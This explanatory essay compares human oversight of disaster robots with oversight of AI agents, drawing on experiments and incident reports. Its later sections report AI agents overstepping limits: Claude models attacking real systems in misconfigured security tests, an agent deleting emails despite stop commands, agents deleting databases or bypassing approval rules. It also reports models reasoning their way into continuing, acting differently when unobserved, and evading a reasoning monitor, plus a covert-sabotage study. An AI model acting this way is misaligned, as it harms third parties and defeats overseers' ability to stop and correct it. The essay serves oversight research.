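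IHMC's operators heard a beep when the robot's balance was off by about 2 centimetres, and the beeps became more frequent as the error grew. At 4 centimetres the software stopped the arms. The operators no longer had to check every movement three times for collisions, and IHMC reported that its robot walked faster and fell less often once the operators knew that a fall would not be fatal. Although WPI-CMU recommends going slowly and IHMC found that speed did no harm, both teams relied on software to detect the problem and stop the movement before a person had to understand it.

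Robots that search also benefit from help. In the CSIRO team's cave runs, operators who redirected robots to new areas gained two extra finds. The gains were larger in Brisbane and at the Subterranean Challenge, where a person got a robot past a narrow gap or through fog. During an autonomous mission in Brisbane, an operator watched a four-legged robot walk into tall grass and fall. He would have moved it away, but the rules did not allow him to.

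Many useful interventions were small. One operator said that a robot failing to get through a zigzag corridor needed only a waypoint at the far end. He also described briefly tapping the joystick to get robots clear of obstacles. A waypoint leaves the balancing and steering to the software, so the supervisor has fewer ways to tip the robot over.

### A rule for taking over

A simple rule illustrates the trade-off. Step in when

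p × L > c + q × L

Here p is the chance that the robot fails if left alone, L is the loss if it fails, c is the time lost to the takeover, and q is the chance that the takeover goes wrong.

As an invented example, suppose a failure loses 30 minutes of searching, a takeover takes 2 minutes, and 5 per cent of takeovers also end in failure. If the robot has a 10 per cent chance of failing, leaving it alone loses 3 minutes on average. Taking over loses 2 minutes plus 5 per cent of 30, or 3.5 minutes, so the supervisor should wait. If the robot's chance of failing is 20 per cent, leaving it alone loses 6 minutes on average, so she should take over. The two options lose the same time on average when the robot's chance of failing is just under 12 per cent.

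The break-even point depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. It rises to about 22 per cent if other robots are waiting for her and a takeover effectively takes up 5 minutes instead of 2, or if she is a beginner who fails in 15 per cent of her takeovers. If the loss from a failure is ten times as large, the 2 minutes hardly matter, and she should step in whenever the robot is clearly more likely to fail than she is.

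The rule leaves out the option of waiting. A robot that has stood still for ten seconds may free itself in the next ten, and waiting does little harm if the robot is stable. Waiting is much riskier if the robot is sliding towards a ditch, because the supervisor may not get a second chance to decide.

The hardest number to estimate is p. A supervisor who always steps in never finds out what the robot would have done, so she can overestimate the danger for years. Even the two expert operators in Brisbane had underestimated their robots. One of them recommended that new operators begin by watching autonomous runs. That seems an easy way to improve their estimates, as long as they also see the runs in which the robots fail.

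### Experts and novices

The tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which novices intervened earlier than more experienced people, also measured whether the interventions helped. The 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 intermediates and five experienced users. In each of four tunnels, everyone saw the same recorded run and could intervene once by placing a waypoint. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

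After a novice intervened, the robot showed no statistically significant gain in ground covered over when it was left alone. Intermediate and experienced users did better than both. Novices mostly reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still near a wall, while experienced users gave it more time. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty. In another, the robot did better alone than when people intervened. It had no serious trouble until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few people noticed this.

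Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experienced users at 6.8, and intermediates at 4.2, though only 19 of the 27 answered. A team leader who picks the most confident volunteer could easily choose a novice.

The design made early intervention look worse than it might be in the field, because a participant who acted early could not try again, whereas a real supervisor could. The degrees of freedom in the published analysis also imply that it treats the 108 interventions as independent, although only 27 people made them. This makes the differences between the groups look more certain than they are.

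Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help rather than having to judge for themselves when to take over. That would relieve the supervisor of the first step, noticing, and part of the third.

### Robots that ask for help

The simplest way for a robot to request help is to follow a fixed rule, such as sending an alert when it has stopped moving. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) compared such a rule with software that learned when to send alerts. They trained the software on 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add. The software was meant to send an alert only when the robot was unlikely to recover by itself and help was likely to work.

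Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute runs, in random order. One run had no alerts. In another, the robot sent an alert if it moved less than 4 centimetres over more than 12 seconds, or if it explored no new ground for 10 seconds. The third used the learned alerts. Throughout, the participants had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected, much like the supervisors in the Subterranean Challenge.

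| Average per run | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time to recover after an alert | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned alerts, the robot explored 19 per cent more ground than with no alerts and 14 per cent more than with the fixed rule. People's workload was also significantly lower than in either other run. The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant, and people did not trust the robot more or find the learned alerts more useful.

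The better timing probably explains much of the gain, since people could attend to the pictures until the robot needed help. But the fixed rule was a weak baseline, because it sends an alert when the robot explores nothing new for ten seconds, even if the robot is only driving back through a corridor it has already mapped. Jiang and colleagues also tested two more sophisticated alternatives, but only in simulation, where both came closer to the learned policy's performance.

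Even the learned alerts came about once every 56 seconds, and more than a third of them led to no useful help. A supervisor with four such robots would get an alert about every 14 seconds. The training also rewarded exploration and did not penalize damage, so a robot making good progress towards a steep drop would have no particular incentive to alert the supervisor. Such a robot needs a separate safety stop, like the one WPI-CMU used.

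### An AI model as the supervisor

An AI model can also act as the supervisor. Shen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a model that can interpret pictures, watch over a robot doing household tasks in simulated kitchens. The robot was controlled by Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a program that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Typical tasks were turning on a particular burner, or putting two pieces of broccoli in a pot and stirring.

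The supervising model usually checked the pictures after every eight seconds of movement and let the robot continue if it was making progress. If the robot stalled or went for the wrong object, the model first reworded the instruction. The model could take over the arm after two failed attempts at the same step, or earlier if the robot dropped something, moved unsafely or picked up the wrong object. It had to hand control back after a limited number of movements.

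The robot completed 115 of 200 scenes alone and 141 with the model supervising. Under supervision, it completed 37 of the 85 scenes it had failed alone, but failed 11 that it had completed alone.

| The model's strongest action | Rescued | Lost | Succeeded both ways | Failed both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | 10 | 0 | 92 | 2 |
| Reworded the instruction | 12 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Took over the arm | 15 | 9 | 5 | 36 |

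All 11 losses involved an intervention, and nine involved a takeover. In three, the model tried to correct a grasp and missed, and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, so the model could not try again. One intervention may have been a false alarm, because the model told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

A further test casts doubt on whether the interventions ruined the 11 good runs. Shen and colleagues ran the same scenes with software that simply repeated the original instruction every eight seconds. With this software, the robot failed in 19 of the 115 scenes it had solved alone, including all 11 in which it failed under the supervising model. The robot's success in those scenes was evidently fragile, and it might have failed in a rerun without any intervention.

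The same test also reduces the number of rescues that can be credited to the model. Repeating the instruction solved 15 of the 37 rescued scenes, including nine of the ten in which the model only watched. That leaves 22 rescues, and the model intervened in 21 of them, so it still did considerably more good than harm.

Most of the problems occurred after the model had intervened. In 35 cases, the model first intervened immediately after a recorded error. The robot later completed the affected step in 20 cases and failed in 13, and the outcome was unclear in two. Besides the five failed handoffs, safety rules blocked six retries or handoffs, and the robot never recovered two dropped objects. Shen and colleagues also cite a study that predicted a robot's failures early, but the warnings were of little use because none of the four interventions it tried reliably helped.

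The scores also do not reflect the delay caused by stepping in, because the limit on each run counted only the robot's movements. The model made an average of 71 requests per run, and waiting for the answers took 87 per cent of the running time. A real robot on a slope or a drone in the wind may not be able to wait.

The balance between rescues and losses also depends on how good the robot is. Shen and colleagues express this as a break-even condition:

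b × (1 − r) ≤ (1 − b) × s

Here b is the robot's success rate when it works alone, r is the share of its successes that survive supervision, and s is the share of its failures that supervision rescues. In the kitchen scenes, supervision turned 5.5 per cent of all runs from success to failure and 18.5 per cent from failure to success. If b had been 95 per cent, supervision with the same r and s would have lowered the robot's success rate to about 88 per cent. To break even, the supervisor would have had to preserve about 98 per cent of the robot's successes.

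A supervisor may interfere less with a better robot. The robot completed 82 per cent of the single-step tasks alone, and the supervising model turned only two of those 59 successes into failures. But it turned only five failures into successes, so three more losses would have wiped out the gain.

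## Which findings apply to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools and limited human input. A programmer might ask one to repair the checkout page of an online store. The agent reads the code, edits several files, runs the tests and reports that it has finished. The programmer has done little of the work but has to decide whether to trust the result, much like a pilot whose drone has flown a mapping route by itself.

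Most evidence about supervising agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled about a million actions by agents that run on Anthropic's own Claude models, and nearly half were in software engineering.

### Approving, monitoring, interrupting and reviewing

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers and identifies at least four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, monitor it live, and review the result. During a run, the agent may pause and ask permission for an action such as deleting a file. The developer can also read a running log of the agent's actions and reasons, or interrupt to correct it. Afterwards, the developer reads or tests the finished work.

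Disaster robotics has little equivalent to approving an agent's actions one by one, since operators either steer the robot or let it drive itself. Approval of each action is also the first control that people give up. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks before each action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40 per cent.

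Interruptions also increase with experience. Users with about 10 sessions interrupt in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, typically 45 seconds.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the figures allow other explanations. An agent that never pauses for approval probably has longer turns, which leave more time for an interruption. The most experienced users may also have been unusually confident from the start, since the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication averaged about five a day. Not every interruption corrects a mistake. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 per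 cent of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they already had enough help in 7 per cent.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that 93 per cent of permission requests are approved. A rate this high suggests rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent of requests if 20 in 1,000 were harmful. To judge the reviewers, we would need to know how many of the harmful requests they approved. The programmer Simon Willison considers "confirmation fatigue" real and prefers an automatic check to constantly clicking to approve requests, though he points out that the check would have missed 11 per cent of the cases he discusses.

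In the tunnel experiment, most people wanted the robot to ask for help. Claude Code does this, stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments.

### Too much to read

An agent's supervisor usually has too much information, whereas a robot's operator usually has too little. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of programming agents that write 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second. An average adult reads about five, so the agent writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read.

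The causes differ, but there is direct evidence that the result is similar. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a technology firm an agent that works in a web browser. Each person ran three tasks at once, with a log, screenshots and a live view. Person and agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, not counting runs that hit the time limit or a technical fault. In one, the participant believed the log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, though the cart in the browser held only two.

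The researchers then redesigned the display around the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. In a test, 12 people found errors faster with the new display, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the old display that the agent was right. A test this small could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, the result resembles what happened at the competition in Padua, where the operator with the most information had the most trouble.

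Logs of actions also omit what the agent didn't do, such as sources it never opened. For the same reason, Casper and Murphy asked for a record of how much of a void the camera had covered.

### Stop commands that fail

The clearest difference between robots and agents is the risk of losing contact. Concrete walls can cut a robot off from its operator, and Quince's cable snagged at Fukushima, but an agent on a server faces neither problem. Even with a perfect connection, though, a supervisor may be unable to stop the machine.

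*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping types of failure. In 42 incidents, somebody noticed a problem, but an attempt to stop the system, override it or hand over to a person did not restore human control. In one, a director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent delete emails from her inbox. It kept deleting them despite repeated stop commands from her phone, and she had to get to her computer to end the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. In another, an Australian telecommunications firm's software kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

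These are reported cases, so they can't show how often stops fail, and the collection also includes chatbots, voice assistants and a car. But the deleted inbox shows that stops can fail. It also suggests giving the supervisor a stop control that works outside the conversation with the agent, just as a robot's emergency stop works independently of its planning software.

Contact can also fail because the supervisor is absent. Developers told Long and colleagues that they sometimes came back to an agent and found it waiting for an answer to a question they had not noticed. In robotics terms, the agent's lost-link behaviour was to stop. Stopping is usually safe for an agent and only delays the work. An agent that guesses the answer and continues avoids the delay but may build an hour of work on a wrong guess. The choice is the same for a robot out of radio range, but I know of no experiment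 that compares the two behaviours in agents.

### How many agents one person runs

There is direct evidence of overload among people supervising AI agents. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at their own research organisation who regularly ran several agents at once. Most ran two to four, and eight said they usually ran three. The most each had run on their own machine ranged from three to eight, though one had sent small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. All 14 described coordination and monitoring as a burden. Errors and requests for clarification needed attention soonest, but the developers also missed these most often.

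The researchers then built a dashboard that shows which agent is waiting, and tested it with 16 developers. Each developer had two 20-minute sessions, one with the dashboard and one without, with six programming jobs to complete per session.

| Average per person | Without dashboard | With dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Jobs completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
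| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They also didn't have to review the code or merge it into a larger project, so the experiment measures how many agents a person can keep busy, which may be more than they can check.

Under the fan-out formula, a supervisor can handle more agents if she checks their work less. Suppose an agent works alone for 12 minutes and she needs 6 minutes to check the result and assign the next job. She can handle three agents. If she only glances at the result and the whole step takes 2 minutes, she can handle seven. The count of finished jobs will look better, even though she has checked each one less carefully.

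It is plausible, but not established, that the findings on fatigue apply to people who supervise AI agents. One developer said that several sessions left the brain "fried", but the developers studied were rested and could stop work and go home. In Murphy's terms, most work with agents is at worst a novel event. An engineer using agents to repair a failed hospital system at three in the morning is closer to a disaster crew, but neither study of developers covers that situation.

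### Faults that nobody notices

Of the findings from disaster robot deployments, the one best supported by evidence from AI agents is that people miss faults when the visible part of the work looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent fault that the tests did not catch. One silent fault made a billing program ignore refunds. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

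Participants corrected 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome. Inactivity does not explain most of the 43 they left uncorrected.

| How far the checking got | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

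Participants corrected the other two without such targeted checks. The largest drop came between the first and second rows, where people reran a supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, participants had the evidence on the screen but didn't recognise what it meant, as happened with the remains in the steel beam at the World Trade Center. In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

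The tilted camera at Hurricane Ian follows the same pattern, with the drone's correct route corresponding to the passed tests. The experiment also recorded what people checked, which the Florida logs do not. It suggests that telling supervisors to look more carefully is too vague, because most were already looking. They needed to work out which requirement the tests didn't cover.

More skilled programmers corrected more of the silent faults. Beginners corrected 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Feedback may also have helped, since the correction rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent after participants had seen their results. But every participant got feedback, so practice may explain some of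 the improvement. At Hurricane Ian, by contrast, data managers corrected the squads' file names without telling them.

Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure makes people more vigilant, but only briefly. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If vigilance had simply worn off, the correction rate should have returned to the 39 per cent seen among people who had not yet met a visible failure in that round, which is far above 1 in 11. The 1 in 11 result comes from only six people, so chance or harder tasks could account for much of the gap.

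The 39 per cent is also specific to these faults. Correction rates for single tasks ranged from 8 to 75 per cent. Deliberate sabotage seems harder to spot. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, more than 100 developers worked with an agent for about five hours, and 94 per cent failed to detect the sabotage. When a monitoring program warned them, 56 per cent still accepted the malicious code.

### Work waiting for review

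In Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Relying on tests this way shortens the review queue in the same way as raising a detector's threshold, because nobody looks at whatever passes. The parallel with the robots' queue is plausible, but there seem to be no published waiting times for agents' work like those from the Brisbane robots.

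A delay in reviewing an agent's work often does less harm than a delay in reaching a survivor, because finished code can wait on a branch overnight. But a review at the end comes too late if the agent has already sent the email or deleted the file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore argues that people have to assess agents' actions during the run. Developers supervising three agents lack the attention to do that.

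One compromise is to review the irreversible actions first. Anthropic estimates that they make up 0.8 per cent of all actions, so a supervisor who approved only those would have time to think about each one. This depends on software that can recognise irreversible actions, and Claude itself made the classifications behind the estimate. Whether an action is reversible also depends on the setup, since a deleted database can be restored if a backup survives.

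### Interrupting an agent that was doing well

The evidence is weakest on harmful takeovers, in which a person interrupts an agent that is doing well and makes the result worse. None of Wang and colleagues' 12 types covers this, and such a case would rarely reach a public database. Anthropic counts interruptions but doesn't report whether the work turned out better. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from a review of 106 experiments, cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

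The rule for taking over suggests that supervisors should usually interrupt agents sooner than robots. Suppose a failed run wastes 30 minutes, an interruption takes half a minute, and 1 per cent of interruptions ruin the run. Interrupting is then worthwhile once the chance of failure exceeds about 3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the earlier robot example. These numbers are invented, but the threshold is probably lower for agents, because taking control of a robot can make it roll over and taking control of an agent can't. The losses from repeated interruptions can still add up, and a supervisor who understands a subject less well than the agent does may ruin more than 1 per cent of runs by correcting it.

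### A test with the wrong setup

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers seven runs by four models, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

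This was a misconfigured mission, like the Kilauea flight with the outdated altitude limit. In both cases, people set up a machine on a false assumption that a check beforehand could have exposed. The drone's setting was too strict, so it hovered and the pilot could see that something was wrong. But nothing stopped working when the internet setting was too loose, and the models carried on. One of the incidents dates from January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

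The comparison doesn't extend to what the machine did next, because a drone can't weigh evidence about its own settings, while the models had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had rerun the models from various points in the record with altered evidence and changed its mind. It now identified two faults in the models themselves: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued the task even when this could do harm.

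The models differed a good deal in how they responded to signs that their actions were affecting real systems. Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, kept going in reruns that made the setting look more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped on its own when it realised its mistake, but carried on in most reruns.

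The misconfiguration let the models reach real systems, and their own behaviour explains why they attacked them. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. If so, the setup was a necessary cause, but not the only one. The instructions also didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise, and in the fourth incident the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Thierauf and Scheutz's criticism of single-cause failure analysis applies better to these incidents than to most robot failures.

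Finding the incidents was itself a review problem. Anthropic first used AI to search about 141,000 records, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It then scanned roughly 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simple filter picked out. A person spending one minute on each of those would need more than 75 working years. The wider scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

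That is reassuring only as far as the AI reviewer is reliable. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the known cases, those that block actions in real time reliably caught the cases. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is now investigating the incidents with access to the records and Anthropic's staff.

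The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident similar to Anthropic's, in which agents acted against real people during a test, although AISI's testers had given the agents internet access on purpose. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring among the changes AISI made before resuming most of its tests. AISI also describes a separate test that an accidental misconfiguration had made impossible to solve.

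### How agents differ from robots

Some of an agent's actions are too fast for any supervisor to stop. Wang and colleagues describe a programming agent that deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. In 54 of the 60 incidents where somebody could see a failure but had no chance to stop it, the system was working largely by itself. A person can't notice, understand, decide and act in nine seconds, so the protection has to be in place beforehand, like the software that froze WPI-CMU's robot before it could fall.

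A typed instruction is not enough to keep an agent from taking a forbidden action. An agent made by the company Replit deleted a database although its user had ordered a freeze on all changes. Restricting the agent's access is more reliable, if the restriction applies to the agent. Amazon's agent Kiro made a change that took a service offline for about 13 hours. A rule required two people to approve such changes, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's access rights and so bypassed it.

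An operator can also start many copies of an agent, which may all make the same mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real target in four runs. Four robots of one model usually meet different obstacles, so one may get through when another gets stuck. Four copies of an agent with the same instructions and evidence are much less independent, so a supervisor shouldn't take their agreement as confirmation. An advantage of copies is that a developer can correct them all with one update.

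Agents leave much fuller records than robots. Anthropic could restart an agent's run at a chosen step and change one piece of evidence, whereas nobody can rerun the World Trade Center search with a better-lit camera. Agents' records also include the model's stated reasons, which were never in Murphy's mission logs for the pilots. But a model's stated reasons can mislead. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic now says it relied too heavily in July on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

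Pausing is also usually safer for an AI agent than for a robot, which can slide down the stairs if it stops on them. But an agent that stops may leave a payment or a database update half finished, and stopping the telecommunications software did not recall the technicians already on the road.

The last difference is that a model may behave differently in a test than in real use, whereas a robot behaves the same in a drill as in a disaster, apart from the effect of the surroundings. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. But in the simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do on the real internet. More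 generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### What the law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out duties of human oversight for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. An ordinary programming agent usually falls outside this group. The provider must design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can:

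- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

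These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment is in force and gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

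People can meet some of these duties if the equipment allows it. Interrupting the system is the most achievable, but the deleted inbox shows that a stop command can fail altogether. The humanoid that fell when its operators aborted a walk shows why the law requires the system to stop in a safe state. Overriding an output is realistic when the overseer knows the subject and the action hasn't yet taken effect.

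Noticing malfunctions is much harder. The pilots at Hurricane Ian and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had the evidence in front of them but missed faults that were not signalled. Being aware of over-reliance is also a weak safeguard. Participants in the programming experiment knew that the tests were incomplete but still left 61 per cent of the silent faults uncorrected.

Article 14 rightly places most of the burden on the system's design, as Murphy does with disaster robots. But a company could satisfy the wording with a log, a stop button and a trained employee, without knowing whether that employee would notice a fault. It could find out by planting known faults in the system's output, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and counting how many the employee catches during a normal working day.
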